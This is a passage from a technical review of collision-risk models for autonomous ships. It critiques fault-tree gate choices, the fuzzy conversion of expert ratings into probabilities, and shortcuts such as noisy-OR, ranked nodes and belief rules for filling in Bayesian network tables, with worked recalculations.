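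The all-OR structure of the 2024 model is such a choice. Li and colleagues justify it by the experts' opinion that each basic event could lead to the intermediate event above it independently of the others. That is reasonable low in the tree, where, for example, a coding error is always a developer error. But an OR gate means that any one input does produce the output, not just that it could. Because the model uses OR gates all the way up to the collision, any single basic event is enough to cause one.

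With strict gates, each of the 27 basic events is then a minimal cut set on its own. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Human Factor Risk Modeling for Shipyard Operation*, write that a system is more dangerous the more minimal cut sets it has, but the size of the sets matters too. The controller has 59 such sets, more than twice as many as the 2024 tree, and 58 of them require two failures. The propane system has ten, all pairs of failures. The tree for autonomous ships has no pairs, so it contains no backup. The MASS Code, however, calls for mostly independent layers of protection. A shore operator who can take over from faulty software is one such layer, which an AND gate would represent.

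If heavy traffic is an input to a strict OR gate for collision, the fault tree implies that every ship in a busy channel collides. A collision actually requires two ships to be on a collision course and both to fail to avoid it, and traffic mainly affects the first condition.

Softened gates remove the absurd certainty. A defender of the model could add that the probability attached to heavy traffic already allows for the ordinary lapses of ships in busy water. This may give a reasonable figure for traffic alone, but it goes wrong when causes combine. Suppose that a ship meets another on a collision course in 5% of passages in light traffic and 50% in heavy traffic, and that the encounter ends in a collision with probability 0.1% if the ship's sensors work and 10% if they fail:

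| | Sensors work | Sensors fail |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Heavy traffic | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

A softened OR gate that matches the two single-cause entries, 0.0005 for traffic and 0.005 for sensors, gives 1 − 0.9995 × 0.995 = 0.0055 when both causes are present. The correct figure is 0.05, about nine times as high, because a busy channel multiplies the danger of a sensor failure, while the OR gate only adds the two risks. A company that relied on the OR gate would also underestimate the benefit of better sensors, because the model leaves out their effect on the risk from traffic.

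A tree with an AND gate at the top, joining an encounter to a failure to avoid the other ship, would fix this and could keep its OR gates lower down. Two route-planning networks from 2026 do represent the encounter. *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (2026) has a node for whether another ship is on a collision course and another for how close the two ships will come if neither changes course or speed. The network by Gezer and colleagues has separate branches for the encounter, the environment and the waterway, and sums up the evidence in each as negligible or critical. It combines that evidence with weights instead of gates, so the weights and tables the modellers choose determine how far a collision depends on an encounter.

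### Trees and networks for crewed ships and engines

*Risk analysis of collision accidents during underway STS berthing maneuver* (Sökükcü and Sakar, 2023) applies the same combination to a better-understood system, tankers that come alongside each other at sea to transfer cargo. As in the 2024 model, the probabilities of basic events come from experts through fuzzy arithmetic. According to Li and colleagues, the researchers began with tables of zeros and ones and had experts adjust them. A broken mooring line, main engine failure and steering failure contributed most to collisions. Leaving the encounter out of such a tree would do little harm, because the two ships intend to meet.

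Liu and colleagues took the structure for their shipyard study from an existing classification of human error, which runs from unsafe acts through the conditions behind them to supervision and the organisation. The classification serves as a checklist, so the analyst is less likely to end a tree at the worker who made the last mistake. The 2024 model also includes management failures, but under equipment.

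For engines, failure records may be able to replace expert judgement. Jovanović, Karatuğ and colleagues (2026), in *Combined Fault Tree Analysis and Bayesian Network for Reliability Assessment*, took the inputs for a ship's engine from OREDA, a database of failures in oil and gas equipment, and calculated a 34.5% probability of critical failure. They then added spare parts, such as a second pump and second piping in the leakage tree. With two pumps, the engine leaks through a pump only if both fail, so an AND gate replaces one input to the OR gate. The additions cut the probability of external leakage from 9.63% to 6.56%, a fall of 31.88%. A second battery cut the probability of a failed start by 36.45%.

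The paper also reports that a spare pump reduces overheating by 42.78%, but its own table shows a fall from 3.95% to 2.66%, which is about 33%. All these gains assume that the spare and the original fail independently. The network has no node for contaminated fuel, which could disable both pumps at once, just as fog can disable two lookouts.

The 34.5% should be treated with caution, because the paper gives no period of operation for it and the inputs may not be probabilities that a part will fail. Nearly all of them are whole multiples of 0.0067, or 1/149, which suggests that they are shares of about 149 recorded failures. If so, the data show how engines fail but not how often, which is the same gap as in the accident records.

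### Starting from control instead of failure

Software can steer a ship into danger even when every component works as its designers intended. A fault tree can easily miss such cases because it starts from things that go wrong. STPA, one of the methods that the MASS Code mentions, starts from how the ship is controlled. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the ship. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it at all, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then work out scenarios that could lead to each of these unsafe control actions.

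An order to turn to starboard, for example, may come too late even if no part is broken, because the software predicted that the other ship would pass clear or because a shore operator was busy with a second vessel. Gomola and Utne (2024), in *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, cite two comparisons of methods, both of which found STPA best able to cover the important hazards of autonomous ships. Their own version adds detailed models of the software, because the standard diagram becomes unmanageable if it includes every function. They tried it on a semi-autonomous ferry in fog. The ferry's software maps nearby obstacles and calculates collision warnings.

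*Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* describes how to convert the results into a Bayesian network for autonomous ships. Arrows run from causes to loss scenarios, then to unsafe control actions, hazards and finally the loss. A second method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), identifies ways each software module could fail, and its results become further nodes. The means of detecting a failure, which a tree of causes alone would leave out, also become nodes. One hazard in the case study is that another vessel enters the ship's safety domain, the zone around it that others should not enter. The network therefore has a node for the encounter between ships, which the 2024 tree lacks.

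The conversion still has to alter control loops, because a Bayesian network cannot contain a path of arrows that returns to its starting point. If the ship reports its position, the operator corrects its course and the ship reports again, the analyst has to cut the loop or draw a copy of the network for each moment in time. STPA also provides no probabilities, so the tables need as much judgement as those of a converted fault tree, and perhaps more, since the network may have more nodes. A late order to turn is harmless on an empty sea, and an analyst who leaves that condition out of the table makes the same mistake as one who draws an OR gate, which is to treat the late order as sufficient on its own.

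## How are expert words turned into probabilities?

Whether the causes come from a fault tree or from STPA, each basic event needs a prior probability before the network can calculate anything. For the 27 basic events of the 2024 model, Li and colleagues asked 34 seafarers, researchers and shipping company staff to choose from seven phrases, ranging from "very small" to "very large". The team then converted the choices into one number per event, its fuzzy failure probability.

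### Fuzzy sets and fuzzy numbers

Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 to avoid the sharp borders of ordinary sets, to which a thing either belongs or does not. If "low visibility" is an ordinary set that means less than 200 metres, then 199 metres is low and 201 metres is not. In a fuzzy set, each element has a degree of membership between 0 and 1, so 100 metres might belong to "low visibility" with degree 1, 300 metres with degree 0.6 and 2 kilometres with degree 0.

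A fuzzy number is a fuzzy set of numbers with a simple shape. Going from left to right, membership climbs from 0 to 1, may stay there for a while, and falls back to 0. Four corners (a, b, c, d) define a trapezoidal fuzzy number, whose membership at a point x is

(x − a)/(b − a) between a and b

1 between b and c

(d − x)/(d − c) between c and d

and 0 everywhere else. If b and c coincide, the flat top shrinks to a point and the result is a triangular fuzzy number, which needs only three values.

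Li and colleagues took their seven shapes from earlier risk studies, including work on offshore wells and storage tanks:

| Phrase | Meaning on the scale | Fuzzy number |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | Unlikely, but possible in a lifetime | (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2) |
| Small | Likely once in a lifetime | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) |
| Relatively small | Between low and average | (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5) |
| Medium | Occasional | (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) |
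| Relatively large | Likely from time to time | (0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8) |
| Large | Repeated | (0.7, 0.8, 0.9) |
| Very large | Almost inevitable | (0.8, 0.9, 1, 1) |

Neighbouring shapes overlap, so the point 0.45 belongs to both "relatively small" and "medium", with degree 0.5 in each. The axis from 0 to 1 measures how possible the event seems, not its probability. An expert who ticks "medium", which is centred on 0.5, does not mean that the event has a 50% chance of happening. A separate formula converts a position on the axis into a probability.

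### Thirty-four votes on one factor

Take the factor "failure to give way", in which the people controlling the ship break the collision rules by not keeping clear of another vessel. Of the 34 respondents, 5 chose "very small", 6 "small", 10 "relatively small", 3 "medium", 5 "relatively large", 4 "large" and 1 "very large". (The paper's prose swaps the counts for "small" and "relatively small", but its arithmetic uses them in this order.)

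The researchers begin by averaging the votes corner by corner, with equal weight for each respondent. For the left-hand corner:

(5 × 0 + 6 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.8) / 34 = 9.9/34 = 0.2912

The other corners work the same way, with a triangle's peak counted twice, and the average is (0.2912, 0.3765, 0.4382, 0.5353).

The next step, defuzzification, reduces this shape to a single score s. Li and colleagues use the centre of gravity, the point at which the shape would balance if someone cut it out of card:

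s = 1/3 × [(c + d)² − cd − (a + b)² + ab] / (c + d − a − b)

With the four corners above, s = 0.4109. The last step converts the score into a probability:

probability = 10^(−K), where K = 2.301 × ((1 − s)/s)^(1/3)

(1 − s)/s is 1.434 and its cube root is 1.128, so K is 2.595 and the probability is 0.0025, or one in 400. This becomes the factor's prior probability in the Bayesian network.

### Where does 2.301 come from?

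The formula goes back to the Japanese engineer Takehisa Onisawa. *Performance Shaping Factors modelling using human error possibility and Fuzzy integrals* (1986) proposed an "error possibility", a fuzzy set built from the average rate of an error and its lower and upper bounds. Onisawa's *Sensitivity Analysis in Fuzzy Reliability Analysis* (1988) also made this possibility depend on conditions such as the operator's stress. Both methods used error rates as inputs.

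The curve that links the two assumes that people sense magnitudes roughly on a logarithmic scale. In base-10 logarithms, it gives an error with probability p the score

s = 1 / (1 + [log(1/p) / log(1/p₀)]³)

where p₀ is a reference rate. Onisawa needed a typical rate for errors in routine work, which the literature put between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and took 0.005. The logarithm of 1/0.005 is 2.301. Solving the equation for p gives the formula in the 2024 model, which runs the other way, from a score to a rate.

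A score of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.005 whatever the event. If all 34 respondents had answered "medium" for pirate attacks, the model would have given pirate attacks the error rate of a person doing a routine task. *A Hybrid Approach for Fault Tree Analysis*, by Purba, Lu and colleagues, used the same conversion for a nuclear emergency cooling system and left investigating it in real cases to future work.

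The cube root matters as much as the reference rate. Without it, the score of 0.2 for "small" would give a probability of about 0.0000000006 instead of 0.0002, which is more than five orders of magnitude lower.

### What is one word worth?

The paper's scale also lists a yearly failure rate for each phrase. These rates play no part in the calculation, but they make a check possible. The last two columns of this table are recalculations, not results from the paper. They show the score and the probability that a factor would receive if every respondent chose the same phrase:

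| Phrase | Failure rate on the scale, per year | Score | Probability from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | below 0.000001 | 0.078 | 0.0000057 |
| Small | 0.0000025 | 0.200 | 0.00022 |
| Relatively small | 0.000025 | 0.350 | 0.0015 |
| Medium | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.0050 |
| Relatively large | 0.0025 | 0.650 | 0.013 |
| Large | 0.025 | 0.800 | 0.036 |
| Very large | above 0.025 | 0.922 | 0.098 |

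The two columns roughly agree at the top of the scale, but for "small" the formula gives a figure almost 90 times the scale's own figure. The description, "likely to happen once during lifetime", matches neither figure. Over a ship's 25-year working life, it would mean a rate of about 0.04 a year, whereas an event at the listed rate of 0.0000025 a year would happen about once in 400,000 years. A respondent who went by the description would tick a different box from one who went by the rate.

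The units do not match either, because the scale is in failures per year, while Onisawa's reference rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one. If 0.0025 is a yearly probability, an autonomous ship fails to give way about once in 400 years. If it is the probability per encounter, a ship that should give way 1,000 times a year fails to do so two or three times a year.

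For some factors, it is unclear which event the probability describes. Li and colleagues write that their questionnaire covered "the possibility of collisions caused by each factor", but the network uses the answer as the probability that the factor is present. The highest value, 0.0083, is for heavy traffic. As a share of time, that is about three days a year, which is implausibly low for a ship that calls at ports. If the value is the chance that traffic causes a collision, it should not be used as a prior, because the network separately applies the probability that traffic leads to an accident.

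### The same votes, other choices

Each step of the conversion involves a choice that another analyst might have made differently. The next table keeps the 34 votes on failure to give way and changes one choice at a time. Apart from the first row, all the figures are recalculations:

| Method | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.411 | 0.0025 |
| Convert each vote first, then take the ordinary average | none | 0.010 |
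| Convert each vote first, then take the geometric mean | none | 0.0012 |
| Replace the centre of gravity with a distance measure | 0.574 | 0.0082 |
| Replace the centre of gravity with an area measure | 0.138 | 0.00006 |
| Use a reference rate of 0.01 instead of 0.005 | 0.411 | 0.0056 |
| Use a reference rate of 0.001 instead of 0.005 | 0.411 | 0.0004 |

Averaging the converted probabilities quadruples the result, because the five people who chose "large" or "very large" account for 71% of the total. Converting before averaging is justified if the analyst thinks each respondent equally likely to be right, since the laws of probability then require the ordinary average of their probabilities. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, gives a compromise between orders of magnitude and reduces the effect of extreme values. The published method is closer to the geometric mean because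 it averages positions on a roughly logarithmic scale.

The distance measure comes from the cooling system study by Purba and colleagues, who find the centre of the shape both horizontally and vertically and measure its distance from the origin. Because the height also counts, even a low rating gets a middling score. In their example, a trapezoid centred on 0.2 scores 0.487, and its failure probability is about 20 times what the centre-of-gravity method would give.

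Purba, Lu and Zhang, in *An Intelligent System by Fuzzy Reliability Algorithm in Fault Tree Analysis*, use the area measure, which depends mostly on the left-hand side of the shape. They designed it for nuclear components, which fail far less often than people do, and use it with a different set of seven shapes. The 0.00006 it gives for ship ratings is therefore not a serious estimate for failure to give way. But the area measure and the centre of gravity also differ widely on the paper's own scale. Its "moderate" is a triangle centred on 0.5, for which the area measure gives a probability of about 0.00006. The centre of gravity would give 0.005 with the same formula, nearly 80 times as much.

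The last two rows both use values from the range of routine error rates from which Onisawa chose 0.005, but their results still differ by a factor of 13.

Changing the reference rate doesn't change the ranking of the factors, since a higher score always means a higher probability. But the ranking can change if the analyst converts the votes to probabilities before averaging them, instead of after. Suppose that all 34 respondents rate one factor "medium", while 28 rate another "small" and 6 rate it "very large". The published method, which averages first, gives the first factor 0.0050 and the second 0.0012. Converting first leaves the first factor at 0.0050 but raises the second to 0.017.

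### Why do all 27 factors look alike?

The formula's results span about four orders of magnitude, from "very small" to "very large". The 27 factors in the 2024 model occupy a small part of that range, from 0.0019 for overloading to 0.0083 for heavy traffic. The probabilities for hackers, coding errors, fog and poor training are all within a factor of about four of one another.

The true probabilities may be that close, but the method would produce such results anyway when respondents disagree. Averaging scattered votes moves the score towards the middle of the scale, which corresponds to a probability of 0.005. In the extreme case, half the respondents say "very small" and the other half "very large". The average shape is then (0.4, 0.45, 0.55, 0.6), its centre is 0.5, and the probability is 0.005, the same as if all 34 had chosen "medium".

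The width of the average shape does not show the disagreement either, because averaging the corners also averages the widths. A panel split between the two ends of the scale gets a shape 0.2 wide at its base, and so does a panel that unanimously answers "medium". The width shows only how loosely the phrases are defined.

### Can anyone check the conversion against real failures?

Nuclear plants have failure records, so Purba, Lu and Zhang could compare their results with recorded probabilities for a reactor shutdown system in the United States. Nearly all were within 10%. The exception was a component with a recorded failure probability of 0.0076, for which the method gave 0.0010. The method can't give a probability above 0.00103, which is the result when every expert answers "very high".

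The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratings did not come from a panel. The researchers describe them as illustrative and selected them by simulation to match the known values as closely as possible. The exercise shows that some combination of words can produce almost any probability below the ceiling, but it does not show whether real experts would have chosen those words. *A fuzzy reliability assessment of basic events of fault trees*, a related paper, also evaluates the approach favourably, based on a comparison with operating records from nuclear plants.

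The nuclear group could at least adjust its shapes until the results fell within the range of recorded failure rates, but Li and colleagues had no such records for autonomous ships.

Liu and colleagues' shipyard study used Onisawa's formula in a way further from its original use. Five experts compared the causes of an accident in pairs, judging which contributed more, and the researchers turned these judgements into weights for each cause's relative importance. One worker error received a weight of 0.0853, which the formula converts into a probability of about 0.000008. But such comparisons don't measure how often anything happens. If every cause became ten times as common, the weights and the resulting probabilities would stay the same.

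### The case for fuzzy ratings

The practical argument for the method is that people find it easier to choose a phrase than a number. A ship's captain may be sure that radar failure is rarer than bad weather but not know whether to write 0.003 or 0.0003. If pressed for a figure, some captains would refuse to answer, and others might give one more precise than their knowledge justifies. Li and colleagues received complete answers to 34 of the 40 questionnaires they sent out.

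Keeping the vagueness of the answers until the last step makes almost no difference in the 2024 model, although supporters see it as another advantage of fuzzy numbers over a plain scale from one to seven, which would discard the vagueness at once. If each of the seven phrases is replaced by a single number, the centre of its shape, the 34 votes on failure to give way average 0.4106 instead of 0.4109, and the probability is still 0.0025.

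The method could use the shapes better by carrying the whole range through the model. The outer corners of the average, 0.2912 and 0.5353, convert to probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0064, so a reader would see an eightfold spread instead of a single 0.0025. Some fuzzy fault trees pass such ranges up through the gates to give a range for the top event. The range would still understate the disagreement among the respondents, whose individual answers convert to probabilities from 0.0000057 to 0.098, because it reflects only the width of the shapes assigned to the phrases.

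### Is vagueness a kind of uncertainty?

Statisticians have objected to fuzzy methods on more basic grounds. The best-known critic, the British statistician Dennis Lindley, argued in the 1980s that probability is the only satisfactory way to describe uncertainty. In 1982 he published an argument about people who express their uncertainty in numbers of any kind and then receive a penalty that depends on how far the numbers were from what happened. Under fairly general conditions, people whose numbers cannot be translated into probabilities could have chosen other numbers that gave them a smaller penalty whatever happened.

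Suppose an expert assigns 0.6 to "the sensor will fail" and 0.6 to "the sensor will work". The rules of probability forbid this because the values sum to more than 1, but a theory of possibility may allow it. If the penalty is the sum of the squared errors, it is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether the sensor fails or works. Values of 0.5 and 0.5 would have given a penalty of 0.50 in either case.

Fuzzy theorists reply that this objection is wrong about what membership measures. Zadeh argued that probability and fuzzy logic complement each other, because probability deals with whether something will happen and fuzzy logic with how well a description fits. A navigator who reads a visibility of 300 metres from an instrument knows the visibility but may still hesitate to call it low. No later event will settle whether it was low, so the membership value cannot be scored against an outcome.

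The reply is fair for descriptions such as "low visibility". But if no event can prove a membership value wrong, it is hard to justify giving 300 metres a membership of 0.6 rather than 0.4, or ending "small" at 0.3. Textbooks accept intuition as one way of choosing the shape of a membership function. Experts could agree on a shape by convention, but there is no agreed test of whether it is right.

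The dispute matters less for the collision model than it may seem, because the fuzzy part ends before the Bayesian network begins. The network takes 0.0025 as an ordinary probability, multiplies it and updates it by Bayes' rule. A ship either gives way in an encounter or does not, so Lindley's standard applies to the number that enters the network, even if a fuzzy theorist is right about the words that produced it. About one in 400 of the factors assigned a probability of 0.0025 per encounter should occur in each encounter, but no step in the conversion makes this likely.

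A probabilist can also work with words by treating a phrase as evidence about the number the speaker has in mind. Researchers would show experts events with known frequencies, such as 1 in 1,000, and count how often they call each frequency "small". The resulting curve resembles a membership function, except that further experiments could show it to be wrong. A simpler option is to print ranges on the form, so that respondents choose between, say, "once in 10 to 100 encounters" and "once in 100 to 1,000". The captain still doesn't have to decide between 0.003 and 0.004, and the order of magnitude comes from the captain instead of from a reference rate for routine human error.

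## How are conditional probabilities filled in without data?

In the 2024 model, fuzzy ratings give the probability that a coding error is present, but not the probability that a coding error leads to a developer error or that a developer error leads to a collision. Those probabilities go into the conditional probability tables. Modellers of crewed ships can estimate them from counts of past accidents, but modellers of autonomous ships have to ask experts, and the tables soon become too large for experts to fill in.

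### Sixty-four questions for one node

If an effect has two states and n causes with two states each, its table has 2^n rows, and each row needs one probability. Two causes need 4 probabilities and six need 64.

In the 2024 model, the node for the ship's structure and performance has six causes: radar failure, overloading, poor ship design, and weaknesses in recognising targets, judging the situation and understanding the surroundings. To fill in one of the 64 rows of its probability table, an expert would have to consider an overloaded ship with a failed radar and none of the other four problems. Few people could say how the probabilities in that row should differ from those in neighbouring rows.

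Intermediate events reduce the work of filling in the tables. If all 27 basic events pointed directly at the collision, its table would have 134 million rows. Because they pass through groups such as "developer errors", the model has 13 tables with 184 rows in total. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013, first published in 1987) used the same approach in a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. The expert, a plant pathologist, thought waterlogging and cold had identical effects, so Henrion merged them into one variable, which cut the work on each of four tables to a third.

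Even so, 184 rows are a lot to ask each of 34 respondents about. Noisy-OR needs only one number per arrow, or 42 in this model.

### Deriving noisy-OR

Suppose that each cause, when present, produces the effect with its own link probability pᵢ, and that whether it succeeds does not depend on the other causes. The effect is then absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. For two causes the chance of that is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂), and in general

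P(effect) = 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ)

where the product runs over the causes that are present. If every link probability is 1, this is an ordinary OR gate.

Li and colleagues work through the node for developer errors, which has two causes. The link probability is 0.5754 for poor system design and 0.5787 for coding errors:

| Poor system design | Coding errors | Calculation | Probability of a developer error |
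|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 − 0.4246 × 0.4213 | 0.8211 |
| Present | Absent | 1 − 0.4246 | 0.5754 |
| Absent | Present | 1 − 0.4213 | 0.5787 |
| Absent | Absent | 1 − 1 | 0 |

Drużdżel's lecture slides, *"Canonical" Models*, set out the assumptions behind the noisy-OR rule. Each cause must be able to produce the effect by itself, the mechanisms must work independently, and any causes missing from the model must be independent of those in it. Li and colleagues also require the causes to be independent of each other, which is stricter than necessary. Bad weather can make radio failure more likely without breaking the rule, provided that the two then act on the ship independently. The 2024 model has no arrow between them, though the rule would have allowed one.

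The example's link probability of 0.5787 is also odd, because a coding error is by definition a developer error, so the probability should be 1. The lower value makes sense only if "developer error" means something narrower, such as a mistake serious enough to affect navigation, and the paper does not define it that way.

### Where do 0.5754 and 0.5787 come from?

Li and colleagues write that they obtained the link probabilities, like the priors, by applying fuzzy theory to the questionnaire answers. That can't be the full explanation, because both links are near 0.58 and the last step of their conversion never gives more than about 0.098, even if all 34 respondents choose "very large".

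The two numbers are most likely scores, meaning positions on the axis from 0 to 1 before the last step. A score of 0.5754 would be an average rating between "medium" and "relatively large". If the team had applied the last step to these scores, as it did for the priors, the links would have been 0.0083 and 0.0085, nearly 70 times smaller.

The difference matters because most basic events pass through three links on the way to the collision. If the other links resemble the two published ones, a basic event that is present produces a collision with a probability of about 0.57³, or 0.19. With links of 0.0083, that probability would be below one in a million. Raising every link by a fifth raises it by about 70%. The reduction across the three links is the main reason the model gives a collision probability of 1.9%, when strict OR gates would give 10.5%.

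The survey is hard to match to the model. It had 19 questions, but the model needs 69 numbers (27 priors and 42 links). One question can collect several ratings, so 19 may have been enough, but the paper does not explain which answers went into which number. The links cannot reuse the answers behind the priors, because those answers gave scores of 0.4303 for poor design and 0.4144 for coding errors. The questions would also need different wording, since a prior is about how often ships have badly designed systems, while a link is about how often a ship with a badly designed system and no coding errors suffers the consequence.

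### The missing leak

The zero in the last row of the table above means that, in the 2024 model, a developer error cannot happen without poor design or a coding error. In the same model, a ship cannot collide unless at least one of the 27 factors is present. But a developer might train the recognition software on too few pictures of small boats at night, which is arguably neither a design fault nor a coding error.

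A leak probability p₀, like the one in the model of the industrial controller, allows for such cases. It behaves like an extra cause that is always present:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ)

This form comes from Díez (2013, first published in 1993), in *Parameter Adjustment in Bayes Networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate*. It needs link probabilities that exclude the leak, so the expert has to imagine that all other causes are absent, known and unknown. Henrion's version asks only that the other listed causes be absent. The answer then already includes the leak, and the formula divides it out by replacing each (1 − pᵢ) with (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p₀). With a leak of 0.01, the example becomes:

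| Causes present | No leak | Leak, Díez | Leak, Henrion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8211 | 0.8229 | 0.8193 |
| Poor design only | 0.5754 | 0.5796 | 0.5754 |
| Coding errors only | 0.5787 | 0.5829 | 0.5787 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Researchers could answer only Henrion's question from records, because nobody can observe whether all unknown causes are absent. In an experiment, however, people seemed to answer Díez's question more accurately.

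The choice of formula barely changes the table, but the leak itself changes the model a great deal because both causes are rare, with priors of 0.0030 and 0.0026. A leak of 0.01 roughly quadruples the overall probability of a developer error, from 0.32% to 1.32%. It also lowers the probability that at least one of the two listed causes is present when a developer error is known to have occurred, from 100% to 25%.

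If all 13 tables had a leak of 0.01, the collision probability would rise from 1.9% to about 7%, again assuming links like the published ones. Leaving the leak out is also a guess, because it assumes a leak of zero, and it lowers the estimated collision probability.

### Causes that need each other, and barriers

Noisy-OR badly underestimates risk when causes do their harm mainly in combination, as heavy traffic and failed sensors do, and raising the link probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that in a given encounter a software misjudgement alone leads to a collision with probability 0.01, and so does a lost radio link alone. Both together lead to a collision with probability 0.50, because the shore operator can no longer correct the mistake. Noisy-OR gives only 0.0199 for the pair. To reach 0.50, each link probability would have to be 0.29, which is 29 times the actual probability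 of a collision from either failure alone.

The recursive noisy-OR rule, published in 2004, accepts separate estimates for combinations of causes and uses them to fill in the rest of the conditional probability table. Anand and Downs tested it in *An Empirical Validation of Recursive Noisy OR (RNOR) Rule for Asthma Prediction*. The expert has to know which combinations matter, and that may be the hardest part for autonomous ships.

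Noisy-OR also fails for barriers, such as an alarm that alerts a distracted operator. The alarm should lower the probability of a collision, but adding a cause to noisy-OR can never lower the probability of the effect, because every factor (1 − pᵢ) is at most 1. Relabelling the node as "alarm absent" doesn't help, because a missing alarm could then cause a collision when nothing else is wrong.

Drużdżel describes a more general rule, the DeMorgan gate, that can represent such factors. Besides ordinary causes, it allows inhibitors, which suppress the effect, requirements, without which the effect cannot happen, and what Drużdżel calls barriers, which are safeguards whose absence can produce the effect. For a ship, sensor failure could be a cause, a working alarm an inhibitor, and another ship on a collision course a requirement. If sensor failure leads to a collision in 30% of such encounters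 and the alarm prevents 80% of those collisions, the probability of a collision when the sensor fails but the alarm works is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. Each factor still needs only one number, so the gate would have taken the experts no more effort than noisy-OR.

### Ranked nodes

Noisy-OR suits causes that are either present or absent. Fenton, Neil and Caballero devised the ranked nodes method in 2007 for variables that differ by degree, such as training and workload. Each variable has ordered states, such as low, medium and high, which divide a scale from 0 to 1 into equal parts. The effect follows a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1 and centred on a weighted average of the causes.

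Suppose that the quality of a shore operator's monitoring depends on training, with weight 2, and on the quality of the displays, with weight 1. Training is high and the displays are poor. Using the midpoint of each state for simplicity, these are 5/6 and 1/6, so the centre is

(2 × 5/6 + 1 × 1/6) / 3 = 0.61

If the analyst gives the curve a standard deviation of 0.15, about 3% of its area falls in the low third of the scale, 62% in the middle third and 35% in the high third. These three percentages fill one row of the table. The analyst uses the same two weights and standard deviation to calculate the other eight rows.

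Experts have to judge the weight of each cause and the spread of the result, and the analyst has to choose how to combine the causes. An average lets good training make up for poor displays. If the displays are so poor that no operator could see the other ship, a rule that follows the worst cause would fit better. The weights and the spread are hard to judge directly, so experts usually adjust them by trial and error until the table looks right. Because the result is a grade, the model needs another step to turn "low" monitoring quality into a collision probability.

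### Belief rules

Chang, Kontovas and colleagues (2020), in *Risk assessment of the operations of maritime autonomous surface ships*, used rules of the form "if these ratings, then this risk". Nine experts rated how likely each hazard is, how severe its consequences are, and how likely it is to go undetected, each on a five-grade scale. An expert could spread a rating over several grades as degrees of belief, such as 85% "very low" and 15% "low".

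The researchers combined the experts' ratings by evidential reasoning, which builds on a theory of partial evidence by Dempster and Shafer. They chose it partly because it can handle an expert whose percentages do not add up to 100%. Take two experts with equal weight. One puts 100% on "low", and the other puts 60% on "low" and 40% on "average". Each belief is multiplied by the expert's weight of 0.5, and the rest stays uncommitted:

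| | Low | Average | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expert B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For "low", the method adds the products where both experts support it, or where one does and the other is uncommitted: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. For "average", the sum is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The method drops the product where the experts contradict each other, which is also 0.10. Rescaling 0.55 and 0.10 to sum to 1 gives 85% for "low" and 15% for "average". A plain average would have given 80% and 20%, so evidential reasoning strengthens the view that the experts share.

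The rules then turn the three combined ratings into a risk grade. With five grades on each scale, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 rules, which together form the conditional probability table. Rule 2 covers a hazard that has a very low likelihood and negligible consequences and is unlikely to go undetected. Two of the three ratings are at the lowest grade and one is at the second lowest, so the rule assigns 0.67 to "very low" risk and 0.33 to "low" risk.

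The other published rules also give each rating a weight of one third. If all 125 rules do, the table is equivalent to a simple average of the three ratings. For coding and programming errors, the combined ratings put 2% on the highest grade of likelihood, 38% on the highest grade of severity and 17% on the highest grade for going undetected. The probability of "very high" risk is then (2 + 38 + 17)/3 = 19%, which can be calculated without a network.

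Under this pattern, a hazard that almost never happens, but would be catastrophic and impossible to detect, gets 0.67 for "very high" risk, because its rarity carries only a third of the weight. An analyst who multiplied probability by consequence might rank it far lower. Different weights would change this, but someone would have to justify them. The output is also a grade of risk, which a regulator cannot compare with a collision rate.

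### How close do the shortcuts come?

Researchers can test a shortcut for filling in a probability table by using it to rebuild a table that already exists. In the apple tree network, Henrion's expert had estimated all eight probabilities for late-season growth, which makes the trees more vulnerable to cold. The expert gave 0.1 with no listed cause, 0.6 after a warm autumn, 0.8 after late pruning and 0.9 after both. Noisy-OR with a leak needs only four numbers to fill in the whole table, and it gives 0.91 for the two causes together. For a table on the loss of fine root hairs, a version of noisy-OR for causes with several levels needed 5 numbers instead of 18. The largest difference from the expert's figures was 0.15.

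Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2013), in *Knowledge Engineering for Bayesian Networks*, tested how well noisy-MAX, which extends noisy-OR to variables with more than two states, fitted the conditional probability tables of three existing networks. In two of them, it fitted up to half of the tables well. That is encouraging for a rule with so few parameters, but the modeller of a new system cannot tell in advance which tables it will fit.

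A poor fit in some tables need not ruin the results. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* (Bolt and van der Gaag, 2010) compared the performance of a hand-built, real-life network of moderate size with that of a noisy-OR version. Networks seemed to tolerate the change well, but later work on the reasons found that careless use of noisy-OR can still make results substantially worse. Errors may also matter less in diagnosis, where a doctor needs the right disease to rank first, than in collision estimates, where a regulator needs an accurate probability.

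*Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang, 2016) evaluates five methods that work from limited judgement, including ranked nodes and functional interpolation, for use in models of human error. In functional interpolation, experts fill in a row for every combination of the causes' best and worst states, and a formula supplies the rows in between. The method can therefore capture causes that have an effect only in combination, which a weighted average cannot. But the number of rows experts must fill in doubles with each added cause, and if every cause has only two states, there are no rows left to interpolate.

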